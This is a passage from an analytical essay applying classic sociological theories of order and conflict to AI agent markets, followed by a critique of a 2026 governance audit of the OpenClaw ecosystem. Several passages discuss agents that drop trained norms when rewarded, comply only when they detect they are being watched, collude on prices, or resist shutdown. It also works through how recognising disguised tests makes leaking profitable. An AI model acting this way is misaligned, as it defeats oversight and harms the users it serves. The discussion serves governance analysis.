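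Making a value more general makes it easier to agree on but less useful for settling disputes. Every seller in the translation market could endorse "treat customers fairly", including the one that dropped a digit from a tariff code and refuses a refund. Settling that dispute requires a more specific rule, which the sellers may well disagree about. A defender of Parsons can nearly always find some value general enough for everyone to share, which makes the strong premise hard to refute and, for the same reason, uninformative.

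### Dahrendorf's two models

The German sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf (1958), in *Out of Utopia*, compared Parsons' social system with the imaginary societies of Plato, Huxley and Orwell. He argued that in both, everyone agrees on values, and nothing about the structure sets groups against each other. Changes such as children growing up and taking over their parents' roles only keep the whole going. Rebels are therefore hard to explain. Novelists introduce them through some accident, and Parsons let disturbances enter the system "from whatever source".

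Dahrendorf thought the claim that value consensus holds societies together was either a definition of society or plainly false. He wrote that he had yet to meet a problem that needed a unified value system to explain it. This was a little unfair to Parsons. *The Social System* distinguishes scattered misconduct, which makes a system less efficient, from organised disruption at strategic points, which can threaten its stability. But Parsons had much less to say about why the structure itself would keep producing organised opponents.

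In the alternative that Dahrendorf proposed, change and conflict are normal, and an observer should be suspicious of any organisation without them. People cohere because some of them can constrain others. A society may still have characteristic values, but they are "ruling rather than common, enforced rather than accepted". His book *Class and Class Conflict in Industrial Society* (1959) sets out the two models as paired assumptions, which he admitted were overstated:

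| Integration model | Coercion model |
|---|---|
| Every society is relatively stable | Every society is changing at every point |
| Its parts are well integrated | Conflict occurs at every point |
| Every part helps to maintain the whole | Every part contributes to disintegration and change |
| Order rests on a consensus of values | Order rests on the coercion of some members by others |

Dahrendorf gave each model a problem that suited it. The integration model could explain why large firms began to appoint personnel managers, since big organisations need them and the post fits the values around them. On 17 June 1953, a strike by building workers in East Berlin grew into a revolt against the government. Someone using the integration model could say only that the system was under strain, whereas someone using the coercion model could start from who gave orders to whom.

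Dahrendorf explained social conflict by the way authority is distributed. He followed Max Weber in defining authority as the likelihood that a particular group will obey a particular kind of command, and he attached it to positions, so that an officer has authority over soldiers whatever the officer's personality. In any association, whether a state, a firm or a chess club, only some positions carry authority. The people who hold them have an interest in keeping the arrangement, while everyone else has an interest in changing it. These interests come with the position, even if the people in it haven't noticed them. They lead to open conflict once people can find leaders, communicate and organise freely.

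In a review of C. Wright Mills' book on the American power elite, Parsons complained that Mills treated power as zero-sum, so that one group has it only to the extent that another lacks it. Parsons saw power primarily as a capacity to mobilise people for collective goals. Dahrendorf answered that a prime minister represents the whole country on some occasions and the majority party on others, and that neither role is more basic. Similarly, the maintainers of an agent registry protect everyone when they remove malware, and favour some sellers over others when they decide how to rank search results.

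Dahrendorf did not think anyone could abolish conflict, because its causes lie in authority. Suppression would fail eventually, and a settlement ends one dispute without removing the positions that produced it. He thought regulation could make conflict less violent, but it has three preconditions. Each side must accept that the other has a case, the sides must be organised enough to negotiate, and they must agree on rules that do not favour either in advance. They can then talk directly, call in a mediator, or go to an arbitrator. He was wary of compulsory settlement because an outside body could use it to suppress one side.

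These preconditions amount to a weak consensus. Dahrendorf's account does not require shared ultimate values, but it does require opponents to recognise each other and keep to common rules. He also conceded that conflict needs a shared setting, since French housewives and Chilean chess players have nothing to fight about. His main disagreement with Parsons here is over why people keep to the rules when they lose. Parsons would say that they have internalised the rules. Dahrendorf emphasised that the rules usually protect both sides, which explains compliance only as long as they do so.

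Dahrendorf wanted sociology to keep both models. He compared them to the wave and quantum theories of light, each of which applies to its own range of phenomena, and left open whether they could be combined. The sociologist John Rex, in *Class Without Conflict*, praised his stand against functionalism but complained that Dahrendorf's book "peters out in a rather academic exercise in formal sociology". The complaint has some force, because if authority and conflict exist even in every chess club, Dahrendorf still has to explain why they so rarely lead to revolution there.

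### Lockwood, Wrong and Mann

David Lockwood, a British sociologist, had already criticised Parsons in "Some Remarks on *The Social System*" (1956). He argued that Parsons had many concepts for norms but very few for the "substratum" of social life, the distribution of resources that gives people different interests before any norm applies. Two people may both respect property, but the one who owns the factory gains more from that respect. In the translation market, the substratum includes who owns the servers and who can afford the better model.

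In "Social Integration and System Integration" (1964), Lockwood asked both camps to separate two questions: whether the people in a society get along, which he called social integration, and whether its institutions are compatible, which he called system integration. Marx wrote about both the hostility between workers and owners, a matter of social integration, and the clash between new methods of production and old forms of property, a matter of system integration. Lockwood argued that hostility is much more likely to transform a society when its institutions are also incompatible.

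The distinction is useful for agent populations because agents can behave well toward each other while the procedures they rely on are incompatible. Suppose payments in the translation market become irreversible within seconds, while a refund claim takes a week to decide. Buyers' and sellers' agents may treat each other courteously and accept every ruling, but by then the seller has spent the money and the court has none to return. Asking whether the agents share values would not reveal this problem.

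In "The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology" (1961), the American sociologist Dennis Wrong instead criticised how sociologists used the concept of internalisation. They had borrowed it from Freud, he argued, but used it to mean learning a norm or forming a habit. For Freud, a person could internalise a norm, still be drawn to break it, and feel guilty as a result. Wrong also thought that sociologists exaggerated how far people live for the approval of others. He concluded that people are social without being entirely socialised, so Hobbes' question always remains open.

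Parsons published a reply the following year, and his warning about inferring motives from roles shows that he did not hold the crudest version of the view. But Wrong's objection weakens the inference that someone who has learned a norm will follow it. A developer who trains a model on a confidentiality standard faces the same problem. The model may describe the standard perfectly and apply it in most conversations, but drop it when a task rewards doing so.

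These arguments were mostly about concepts. The British sociologist Michael Mann looked for evidence in "The Social Cohesion of Liberal Democracy" (1970), a review of surveys from Britain and the United States. If Parsons' strong premise were right, people in these stable countries should have agreed on basic values, but Mann found no general agreement. Working-class respondents in particular often endorsed the prevailing values when a question was abstract, for example about opportunity, and rejected them when it concerned their own work and lives.

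Mann inferred that much compliance is pragmatic, in that people perform their roles because they see no realistic alternative. He also inferred that inconsistent beliefs make it harder for them to turn a grievance into a political programme. The better-off held more consistent views, and he suggested that only those who share in power may need a coherent set of values. Survey answers measure people's commitments imperfectly, and the review covered only two countries. Still, it is strong evidence against the claim that a whole population must share ultimate values. It does not rule out a weak consensus, or a stronger one among those in power.

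### Convention and order without consensus

The philosopher David Lewis gave an account of order that needs neither shared values nor a sovereign. In *Convention* (1969), he analysed situations in which people want to coordinate their behaviour and can do so in more than one way. In one of his examples, a telephone call cuts off. If both callers ring back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. In some places the original caller rings back. Everyone expects this, and each person prefers to follow the practice if the others do, though the opposite practice would have worked equally well.

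Much of the order in an agent market could be of this kind. Suppose two agents each gain five cents if they use the same message format and nothing if they don't. Once both use the same format, either would lose five cents by switching alone, so neither needs loyalty or the threat of punishment to keep using it. Such conventions solve double contingency at the second step of Parsons' argument, without internalisation.

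Confidentiality is different because a convention gives sellers no reason not to leak. A seller that can sell a customer's document for £2 without detection gains £2 whether or not the other sellers are discreet. Sellers as a group may be better off if buyers trust them, but each does best by leaking while the others keep quiet. Repeated dealing can give sellers a reason to be discreet if buyers find out about leaks and stay away. Otherwise, the market needs enforcement or sellers who don't want to leak.

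Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who studied with Parsons, went further. In *Social Systems* (1984), he objected that shared values cannot be the original solution to double contingency, because people would already have to be interacting to acquire them. He thought the uncertainty itself leads to a solution. One person does something, perhaps almost at random, and the other reacts. Each reaction narrows what can come next, and expectations build up even though neither person can see what the other is thinking. In earlier work on procedure, he had argued similarly that people can accept a court's decision as binding without agreeing with it.

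Luhmann's account fits rather well when two agents know nothing about each other's training. But it offers less than Parsons' account, because a settled pattern of expectations may be a pattern of mutual cheating. Ruan rejects Luhmann as a basis for the checklist on other grounds, because Luhmann's theory does not explain how agents answer to principals. Parsons' four functions do not explain this either, so Ruan has to add an explanation.

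### Four cases among agents

The first test case is a market in which agents serve principals with opposed interests. Opposed interests do not by themselves refute Parsons, since his argument starts from them. If the importer and the student dealt in person, the student would hold a standard of good work and would also suffer from a complaint. With agents between them, any standard of good work has to operate in the student's agent, while lost income and embarrassment fall on the student. The student can therefore tell the agent to skip the final check whenever saving time matters more to the student than avoiding complaints. Using agents thus breaks the link between standards and interests, which Parsons located in a single person.

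Human societies have faced this difficulty before, for example with lawyers. A lawyer acts for a client but also owes duties to the court, and may not lie to a judge even if the client wants it. Lawyers on opposite sides need not agree on who should win, but they share a set of procedures and belong to a profession that can expel them. This suggests that agents with opposed principals can still share a weak consensus, provided they have some standards their principals cannot override. Developers' behaviour specifications could set such standards, but only for agents whose principals keep using those developers' models.

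Agents that run on one model present almost the reverse problem, because they may agree too well. Suppose most selling agents are disposed to match a competitor's price increase and never undercut it. They can predict one another, no seller deviates, and prices rise. This solves double contingency smoothly, but in a way that the people paying for translations would reject if they understood it. Parsons expected members to correct each other by reacting badly to breaches. Agents with the same disposition see no breach, and if buyers' agents run on the same model, they may regard the high price as fair. The shared standard therefore doesn't lead to useful sanctions. The society also hasn't agreed to the standard, since the developer supplied it, perhaps without knowing.

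Agents that share a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 buyers' agents each have a 1 per cent chance of accepting a given forged certificate. If their errors are independent, about ten will accept it. If they all make the same errors, all 1,000 will accept about one forgery in 100 and reject the rest. The average is the same, but a forger can now keep trying until one design works and then use it on everyone. In Parsons' terms, scattered failures that only lower efficiency have become a failure at a strategic point. Using several models would reduce this danger but make agents' expectations harder to match.

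An agent that complies only when someone is watching has not internalised anything in Parsons' sense. It has what Parsons calls an attitude of expediency, so his argument fails at the fourth step. Sanctions can still work if they are large and likely enough. Suppose a leaked document earns the seller £2 and exclusion from the registry costs it £40. A seller that cares only about money will keep the document private if the chance of detection is above 5 per cent. A registry that makes one job in ten a disguised test therefore deters such sellers from leaking.

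That result depends on how well the tests are disguised. If the agent recognises nine tests in ten, then of every 100 jobs, 90 are real and one is a test that looks real. A job that appears genuine now has about a 1.1 per cent chance of being a test, so the expected penalty is about 44 pence and leaking becomes profitable. The registry could restore the deterrent by raising the penalty to £200, but that would ruin sellers that leak by mistake. People also behave better when watched, but most cannot identify inspectors so reliably, and many would feel some shame at the deception. Parsons relied on such feelings when he argued that people care about others' reactions for more than practical reasons.

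The remaining case is a change of prompt or model, which can replace an agent's dispositions between one job and the next. The agent may have followed the confidentiality standard sincerely, in whatever sense applies to software, for 10,000 jobs. After the student installs a different model, the seller keeps its name, but its record describes the previous model's behaviour. Parsons' fifth step fails here. He could treat internalised standards as lasting because people acquire them slowly and cannot discard them on instruction. The nearest human parallel is a firm that changes owners and keeps its brand, which often misleads buyers. But a firm cannot usually replace its entire staff in a second, at no cost and without anyone noticing.

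Ruan explains how an agent's dispositions might become more durable. After the principal has shaped the agent, it enters the market with an identity recorded on a blockchain and money at stake, then accumulates habits from many sources that may go beyond what its principal intended. Some of this could survive a change of model, for instance in stored memories. Ruan acknowledges that models differ in how faithfully they follow instructions and how easily an attacker can subvert them, but treats the model as part of the agent's body, so replacing it leaves the agent's "personality" intact. If an agent began leaking a buyer's documents after such a change, the buyer would have reason to classify the model differently.

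Rapid replacement has one advantage over human socialisation, which is that it can correct harmful behaviour faster. If a developer discovers that a model tends to collude, the developer can issue a corrected version and remove the tendency from thousands of agents in a day, whereas a human society might need a generation to end a harmful custom.

### Whose conflict is it?

Dahrendorf's model avoids most of these difficulties because it does not require internalised values, but it is also hard to apply to agents. In the quarrel over the refund, the importer and the student are a buyer and a seller with opposed interests in one transaction, and neither can give the other orders. Dahrendorf intended his theory only for conflicts between those who command and those who obey.

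Authority does exist elsewhere in the market, since the registry's maintainers can exclude sellers and the company behind a model can change its terms. These relations could well produce the groups Dahrendorf expected. Small sellers, for example, might organise against the maintainers' ranking rules. But the members of these groups would be students and importers, not their agents. Even if the agents carried messages, gathered complaints or voted as instructed, the interests at stake would still be their principals'.

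Dahrendorf's model gives its strangest result when applied to a principal's authority over an agent, which is the most complete authority in the market. He derived interests from positions, not psychology, so the model, taken literally, gives every agent an interest in changing its subjection, whether or not it wants anything. He was thinking of workers, who have needs of their own and would rather not take orders all day. Nobody knows whether agents have anything comparable. An agent that resists shutdown may be pursuing the task its principal set, in which case the principal's wish to have the task done conflicts with the principal's wish to shut the agent down.

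Agents also change sides more easily than people do. The student's agent sells translations in the morning and may buy a spelling checker in the afternoon. Dahrendorf held that moving between positions weakens class conflict, and that classes cannot form where people can change position at will. By that reasoning, the agents should not form lasting parties. The lasting division is among their owners, because the student still owns one cheap agent and a large translation firm owns 500.

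The coercion model explains a good deal about which principals set a market's rules and which resent them. Applying it to agents requires evidence that they have interests apart from those their principals and developers gave them. The model also needs some revision for cases where agents with no opposed interests do damage together, as with the shared blind spot for forgeries, because no one there is dominating anyone.

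### Enforcement in place of internalisation

Ruan anticipates the objection that some agents will try to get around institutions instead of integrating as Parsons expected. Ruan replies that the checklist is a design specification, so compliance can come from graduated penalties, constitutional limits on authority and economic losses for misconduct. Ruan also argues that the checklist and game theory should be used together, because a designer can use game theory to perfect one institution and still overlook that another is missing.

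This reply rebuts the charge of naivety. A checklist can specify a court without assuming that sellers are honest, just as a building code can specify fire exits without assuming that people are careful. The checklist also no longer needs the strong premise, because a designer can use it without believing that the sellers share any ultimate values.

Ruan keeps a form of internalisation, but uses the word for norms in an agent's configuration, which the principal usually puts there. An agent configured this way may follow a norm regardless of profit and so satisfy Parsons' definition. But the principal may have installed the norm only to avoid a penalty, and may remove it when the penalty lapses. The agent's commitment then rests on the principal's expediency, a foundation that Parsons thought could not hold.

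Ruan's more ambitious hypothesis is that some goals may acquire a privileged place in an agent's computation, much as emotional attachment gives some goals a privileged place in people. Researchers might test this by examining the model's internal workings, for example by altering particular activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If this worked, an auditor could check for internalisation more directly in an agent than in a person, whose convictions must be inferred from conduct. The check would be most useful for agents that behave well only when observed. If the hypothesis fails, Ruan falls back on behavioural records and external enforcement.

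External enforcement covers only some of what the market needs. A smart contract can hold a payment until a file arrives, but it cannot check whether the translation conveys the right legal meaning or whether the seller kept a copy. Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist from whom Parsons took much of this argument, observed that contracts depend on a great deal that is not written in them. A buyer can add a clause for each new abuse, but a seller that looks for gaps will usually find another before the buyer does.

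Someone also has to enforce the rules. If a human arbitrator decides refund claims, a seller can offer a bribe, and a second official who watches the arbitrator can take one too. Parsons raised this kind of objection to Hobbes. Automation removes the problem only for rules that a program can apply unaided, and even then somebody writes the program and can change it. At some point the arrangement relies on people who apply the rules even when they would gain by not doing so. The theory therefore still depends on internalisation, but by the few people who maintain the registry, train the models and judge the disputes rather than by the many agents that trade.

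Mann's survey review makes this smaller version of the theory more plausible than the original, because the better-off people in the surveys held more consistent values. The smaller version requires strong commitment from perhaps a few hundred people, weak consensus on procedures among principals, and conventions for the agents' formats and protocols. Parsons' four functions remain a way to sort what has to be done. His theorem, that a lasting system needs its members in general to want what its values require, no longer applies to the agents themselves.

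What remains looks a good deal like Dahrendorf's coercion model with Parsons' labels on it. The values at the top are those of whoever controls enforcement, and traders comply because they would lose a lot if excluded. Ruan puts a single system of human values at the top, but the importer and the student are both human and they disagree about refunds. A registry that enforces a refund rule has to side with one of them or find a procedure that both accept, and its maintainers can't work out which to do from a cell labelled "ultimate culture".

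## The 2026 audit of an agent ecosystem against a Parsonian checklist

Ruan's *Governance by Design*, published in April 2026, scored all sixteen cells for the OpenClaw ecosystem as it stood in March. Ultimate culture scored zero out of four. Ruan surveyed more than fifty projects, including wallets, job marketplaces, trading services, social networks and voting experiments, using only public material such as security reports, GitHub data and preprints. The survey did not include the companies that train the models, which matters for the result on latency.

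### Four questions for each cell

To get from sixteen cells to 64 items, Ruan applies Parsons' four functions once more inside each cell and turns them into yes-or-no questions:

- **Infrastructure (adaptation):** does the cell have the technical resources it needs?
- **Working mechanism (goal attainment):** does anything actively carry out the cell's task?
- **Coordination (integration):** does the cell exchange anything with the cells around it?
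- **Normative grounding (latency):** do its operations rest on codified values, standards or constitutional principles?

The audit records a yes only if the evidence meets three criteria, and a no otherwise. Someone must have published a specification or built dedicated infrastructure, so a Reddit thread does not count. There must be a record of the mechanism in use. The mechanism must also serve a governance purpose, rather than being a general feature that happens to help. Ruan acknowledges that requiring a record of use favours mechanisms that react to trouble over those designed in advance, which get a no if they have not yet been needed.

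The production cell (A-G) scores two out of four. It earns one point for infrastructure, which includes ClawHub as well as a standard file format for skills and a partnership with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. It earns the other for the scanning itself, which is a working mechanism. It gets no point for coordination, because the scan results do not feed into any reputation system or enforcement body, and none for normative grounding, because the scanner only looks for malicious code and nobody has set a quality standard. In the translation market, such a scan would catch a skill that steals passwords but miss one that gets every tariff code wrong.

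The legislation cell (G-I) scores one point, for MoltDAO, where people and agents can submit proposals and vote, with votes weighted by holdings of the digital dollar USDC. Ruan describes MoltDAO as a hackathon-stage project and gives it the infrastructure point even though it lacks the record of use that the criteria demand. GitHub issues and community forums receive no points because they are general-purpose. Ruan concedes that the criteria may overrate blockchain voting and underrate the discussion elsewhere that any vote depends on.

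The administration cell (G-A), which covers the money and staff for governing, scores zero. In February 2026, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). The foundation was not yet operating when Ruan collected the evidence. Two raters scored all 64 items separately, with high agreement overall, but one initially counted the announcement as infrastructure. After discussion, they agreed on a no because announcing a foundation does not give it a budget or an office.

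### Twelve out of sixty-four

Ruan found evidence for 12 of the 64 items, or 19 per cent. Eight items were borderline. The total would be 11 items if none of these counted and 19 items if all of them did.

| Function | Infrastructure | Working mechanism | Coordination | Normative grounding | Total (of 16) | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adaptation** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
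| **Goal attainment** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Integration** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Latency** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **All** | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 12 of 64 | 11 | 19 |

More than half the cells have some infrastructure, but only three have a mechanism that uses it. In the integration row, for example, ClawHub can hide a suspect skill automatically, but no one hears an appeal from its publisher. Ruan compares this to a city with police but no courts.

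The difference between the rows is less secure than the difference between the columns, which is large enough to remain despite a good deal of disagreement about single items. Latency comes last by two items, and one debatable classification would close the gap. Ruan distinguishes the production cell, which is for checking that a skill works, from the education cell (L-A), which is for certifying that it is safe and trustworthy. A malware scan seems to fit the second description at least as well, and Ruan's roadmap discusses VirusTotal under L-A, as covering security but not quality. The audit already credits the VirusTotal partnership under production and enforcement. Crediting it under L-A too, for infrastructure and a working mechanism, would raise latency to three items, level with goal attainment and integration.

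Ruan treats the zero for coordination as a lower bound, because a developer who takes part in both ClawHub discussions and Moltbook moderation coordinates the two informally without leaving a document. Ruan also writes that coordination stays at zero under generous scoring, but two of the seven items that the generous count adds are coordination items.

The audit separately assesses the flows between the four subsystems, counting one in each direction for each of the six pairs, or twelve pathways in all. These include both directions between the economy and the fiduciary system, even though Ruan's glossary calls the two non-adjacent. Ruan judges none of the twelve functional and nine entirely absent. The other three are at an early stage. Agents can pay through x402, but no treasury passes any of the money to a governing body. Marketplaces exist, but they do not reward compliance with norms.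 Some replies on Moltbook challenge risky posts, and these challenges might one day grow into a demand for shared standards.

The zero for pathways follows from the zero for coordination, so it is not a separate finding. In Ruan's scheme, a pathway can function only if a cell at one end or the other has a yes for coordination, and no cell had one.

Ruan concludes that OpenClaw is not yet a social system in Parsons' full sense, but it already had a busy registry, working payments and a social network with tens of thousands of active agents. The necessity claim is about what a population needs to last. OpenClaw had been public for less than half a year, so a single snapshot of it can neither refute nor support that claim.

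### The same projects twice

Ruan then applies the four functions to the wider infrastructure built for agents. The protocols at its base include x402 for payments, Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol for messages, the Model Context Protocol, which gives agents access to tools and data, and the Agent Network Protocol, which helps them find one another across the internet. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, provides registries for an agent's identity, reputation and verified abilities. Its contracts went live on the main network on 29 January 2026. The infrastructure above the protocols consists of wallets with spending limits and lists of approved counterparties, marketplaces where agents bid for work, forums, and a few governance experiments.

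The pattern resembles the one in OpenClaw. Ruan finds that the projects do a lot for adaptation, make a start on integration with identity and reputation registries, do little for goal attainment, and do almost nothing for latency beyond giving agents places to talk. None of the projects provided a court, a constitution, an induction for new agents, or continuous monitoring of agents' values.

The one exception is the governance scheme of Virtuals Protocol, a platform for agents that trade services. Participants stake money, delegate it to validators, vote, and face penalties. Ruan regards this as a genuine link between economy, polity and community, and attributes it to deliberate design. This link is hard to reconcile with a count of zero functional pathways, since the OpenClaw survey also lists Virtuals Protocol.

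Ruan presents the extension as stronger evidence than the audit of OpenClaw alone. However, the extension does not rescore the 64 items; it assigns each layer of infrastructure to the cells it mainly serves and lists the gaps. Ruan had also already used most of the projects as evidence for the OpenClaw scores, including x402, ERC-8004, the Coinbase and Privy wallets, the job marketplaces, MoltDAO and Moltbook, so finding the same gap in both places provides limited independent confirmation.

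### Does the market neglect latency?

Ruan attributes the gap to incentives. A team that builds a wallet can charge for it, but monitoring values, inducting new agents or drafting a constitution brings in no direct revenue. This reasoning is plausible. If the student in Porto paid for a confidentiality test covering the whole translation market, every seller would benefit from buyers' greater trust, but the student would still earn five cents a page.

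The evidence is weaker than the reasoning. Ruan infers that the gap must come from market incentives, not from OpenClaw's youth or culture, because dozens of independent teams left the same gap. But when discussing whether the findings generalise, Ruan writes that agent ecosystems sharing protocols are not independent, and that treating them as separate cases "overstates the evidential value of apparent convergence".

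The two statements may be partly compatible, because teams surely decide separately to some extent even though their products connect. But Coinbase backs x402, offers wallets for agents, and owns Base, the blockchain where much of this activity takes place. A team that builds on all three has a strong reason to make something that involves payments. The choice of projects also matters, because a survey of mostly wallets, marketplaces and trading services will turn up economic infrastructure whatever the incentives are.

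The institutions may also be missing because the ecosystem is young. Google released the Agent-to-Agent protocol in April 2025, Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and the ERC-8004 contracts went live the same month. If nearly everything in the comparison is new, it cannot show whether the missing institutions are unprofitable or have not had time to develop.

Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI already perform part of latency by training standards into their models. The market paid for this work, presumably because customers would not want a model without it, but the survey left these companies out and so could not count it. A narrower version of Ruan's explanation still holds, because a developer has good commercial reasons to shape its own models but much weaker ones to maintain standards across a population that includes competitors' models and agents whose owners have removed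 the standards.

### A test, and a concession

Ruan uses the explanation to make a prediction about "undesigned" ecosystems, where nobody planned governance before or alongside the technology. At least three out of four should have under 25 per cent coverage of latency and goal attainment. An undesigned ecosystem with over 50 per cent coverage of both functions would refute the prediction, although Ruan would treat a lone exception among several conforming cases as a boundary condition. Coverage of 30 to 40 per cent would weaken the prediction without refuting it.

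Each function has sixteen items, so under 25 per cent means at most three yes answers, and over 50 per cent means at least nine. OpenClaw conforms, with three for goal attainment and one for latency. If each function has to pass separately, it conforms only narrowly, because one more yes would put goal attainment at exactly 25 per cent.

Stating numbers in advance is a strength, and few sociological theories of this scope do it. But the test requires ecosystems that emerged independently, and Ruan says elsewhere that shared protocols make these hard to find. The paper recommends following the same system over time instead. The test also measures how much governance exists, not why. Four low scores would fit the market explanation, but they would fit equally well if the ecosystems were young or if model developers were governing them from outside. A better test would compare ecosystems of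 similar age with different funding, such as one that depends on venture capital and one that depends on public grants.

Ruan also concedes that the mapping of governance tasks onto cells is an interpretive heuristic, "not a falsifiable empirical claim". A prediction that uses the mapping can still be tested. Similarly, a library's classification scheme is neither true nor false, but librarians can test a prediction that the library will own fewer than 100 books on beekeeping once they decide whether a novel about a beekeeper counts. Such decisions affect the result. Assigning the malware scan to a different cell changes the latency count from one item to three, so anyone who wants to test the prediction has to fix these assignments before looking at the next ecosystem.

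### A constitution first, courts later

Ruan proposes to fill the gaps in four tiers.

| Tier | Cells | What to build |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Constitution (G-L), membership and enforcement (I-G) | Machine-readable rules on what agents may do, what rights their principals have and how to amend the rules; lasting identities, grades of membership and graduated penalties |
| **2** | Values (L-L), socialisation (L-G), certification (L-A) | Monitoring for shifts in behaviour, with human review above a threshold; tests before an agent enters shared spaces; quality labels for skills |
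| **3** | Courts (I-I), legislation (G-I), interests (I-A) | Appeals with a human panel; formal proposals and votes; structured forums |
| **4** | Capital (A-A), economic commitments (A-L) | A treasury with published fiscal rules; a body to settle disputes over protocols |

Ruan bases the case for starting early on a comparison with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. ICANN began in 1998, when the internet had about 150 million users, and Ruan argues that rules are easier to establish before habits become fixed. The United States Department of Commerce also backed ICANN. Ruan admits that agent ecosystems have no such backer and takes this as a further reason to hurry, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that the same approach will work.

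Ruan acknowledges that the proposed order is risky because a half-built system may be worse than none. Ruan's example is membership rules without courts, under which an agent could lose its standing and have nowhere to contest the decision. Ruan says the tiers show which institutions depend on which, not that stopping partway is safe. But the roadmap still puts membership in tier 1 and courts in tier 3. If a rival falsely reported the student in the translation market, the student would be expelled under the new rules and couldn't appeal until someone built the courts. Setting up a simple appeal at the same time as the first penalty would avoid this with little extra work.

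Ruan says the constitution similarly depends on content from the values cell in tier 2, and suggests that existing law, such as the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, could supply some of it. The scheme is deliberately neutral about which values go in. EU fundamental rights, American market liberty and China's core socialist values would each fill the cell. The checklist is therefore usable in many countries, but an importer in Leeds would learn very little from a yes for "ultimate culture" about how a refund dispute will end.

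Ruan estimates that the first institutions would cost between one and five million dollars a year, compared with roughly 150 million for ICANN. Small fees on skills and x402 payments could cover part of this. Ruan also notes that regulators and AI safety institutes already pay for monitoring and certification, so the harder task may be getting their work to reach individual agents.

### Ruan's position at NetX

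Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain for agents. A companion working paper from March 2026, which had not been peer reviewed, sets out its design. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) maps NetX's architecture onto Parsons' four functions and derives more than sixty named governing bodies from the sixteen cells. The blockchain permanently records identities, contracts and rulings. Participants stake a token called $NETX and lose their stake if they break the rules.

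The two papers share a central mechanism. After a breach, one institution classifies it against the system's values, another sanctions the offender's membership, a political body amends the rules, and an economic body takes the offender's stake. According to the audit, OpenClaw lacked this sequence when the ClawHavoc attack struck. In the companion paper, Ruan presents it as part of NetX's design.

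So the audit reports a shortage of the things that its author's employer proposes to supply. The scores may still be right, and anyone can check them against the evidence listed for each cell. The roadmap assigns the work to the OpenClaw Foundation, public AI safety institutes and existing voting projects, not to NetX. But the audit's ethics statement covers data and privacy without mentioning NetX. Readers have reason to look closely at judgements that favour blockchain mechanisms, such as giving a point to MoltDAO but none to the forums where OpenClaw's developers argue.

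### OpenClaw and Moltbook after the audit

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, the last month the audit's evidence covers. Ruan worries that Meta's commercial interests will now shape the norms among agents there, and treats the purchase as a case of money displacing influence. The concern is reasonable, though Meta can also afford better security than Moltbook had when its tokens leaked. The checklist has no item for ownership. Latency gets its only point because Moltbook gives agents somewhere to interact, and it would get that point whoever owned Moltbook.

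OpenClaw has changed more. Its announcement describes the OpenClaw Foundation as a non-profit with a full-time team and outside partners. The foundation opened between late spring and early September 2026, since the announcement follows a post on releases from February through May in *Peter Steinberger*, OpenClaw's list of its founder's articles, and Watt's *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (2026) reported the software company's sponsorship on 9 September. By 24 November the foundation had a chief architect, Vincent Koc, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

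The software also changed. On 31 August, Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that the new version added role-based permissions, approval controls and auditing, when public interest had fallen well below its March peak. The documentation for the October release, *v2026.10.1* (OpenClaw, 2026), lists pages on policy as code, identity and roles, and provenance.

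These controls would probably not raise the score much. Franzen describes them as a move towards something an organisation could deploy for its employees, and such permissions let a firm decide what its own agents may do. The importer could require a manager's approval before its agent pays for a translation, but it could not use the same setting to stop the student's agent from selling a customs document to someone else.

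The foundation is a better candidate. An auditor who reapplied the three criteria might still refuse it a point in the administration cell, reasoning that paying engineers to write software is not governance. If the auditor counted its staff and funding as governing infrastructure, goal attainment would rise to four items out of sixteen, so OpenClaw would no longer fall below the 25 per cent that Ruan predicted.

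## Whether missing functions can be read from public documents

Ruan scored 52 of the 64 items as absent. For 24 of those, the stated reason is that the search found no public evidence. These 24 items make up six of the seven cells that scored zero, including the cells for courts, a constitution and ultimate culture. How much an outsider can learn from such a result depends on what mistakes the auditor could have made.

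### Four errors

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether anyone in the translation market takes action against sellers of forged certificates. The auditor reads the registry's rules, finds no procedure for doing so, and writes "no".

The registry may have an unpublished procedure. Its maintainers might keep their list of warning signs private because forgers would study a public one. Ruan acknowledges that the audit cannot detect internal mechanisms that are not publicly documented.

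The auditor may also have seen an arrangement that performs the function but excluded it. One buyer's list of forgers works as a ban, but Ruan's criteria would probably rule it out because it is informal. In the audit itself, people responding to security flaws in OpenClaw coordinated across GitHub and VirusTotal, which one could read as coordination between cells. Ruan scored it as absent because the cooperation was ad hoc. The auditor already has the evidence, so more searching cannot correct this error; only a criterion that allows for Merton's functional alternatives would.

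Public documents can also make a missing function look present. For example, the registry's rules may describe an appeals panel that has never met. Ruan guards against this error by requiring a record of use. The Ethereum Attestation Service can already issue the kind of attestation that Ruan proposes, but Ruan found no institution using it to certify agents' values. Disuse can be hard to interpret, though, since a panel may have no cases because sellers fear it. Ruan suggests that later audits report separately whether someone has specified a mechanism and whether an event has triggered it.

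Finally, the registry may have published its procedure where the auditor did not look, perhaps in a Vietnamese forum or in the registry's own code.

An unpublished, excluded or overlooked mechanism makes a population appear to have less capacity than it does, while an unused one makes it appear to have more. Ruan prefers to understate capacity, reasoning that this is the less dangerous mistake in an audit meant to find gaps. That is sensible if the only harm is that some unnecessary mechanisms get built, but less so if the market replaces a working blocklist with a formal court that doesn't work.

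### What finding nothing is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far an empty search should change the auditor's mind. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the mechanism exists. Let *t* be the chance that a real mechanism leaves a public trace that the auditor finds. Let *f* be the chance of a misleading trace, such as an announcement of a panel that nobody ever set up. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism exists is

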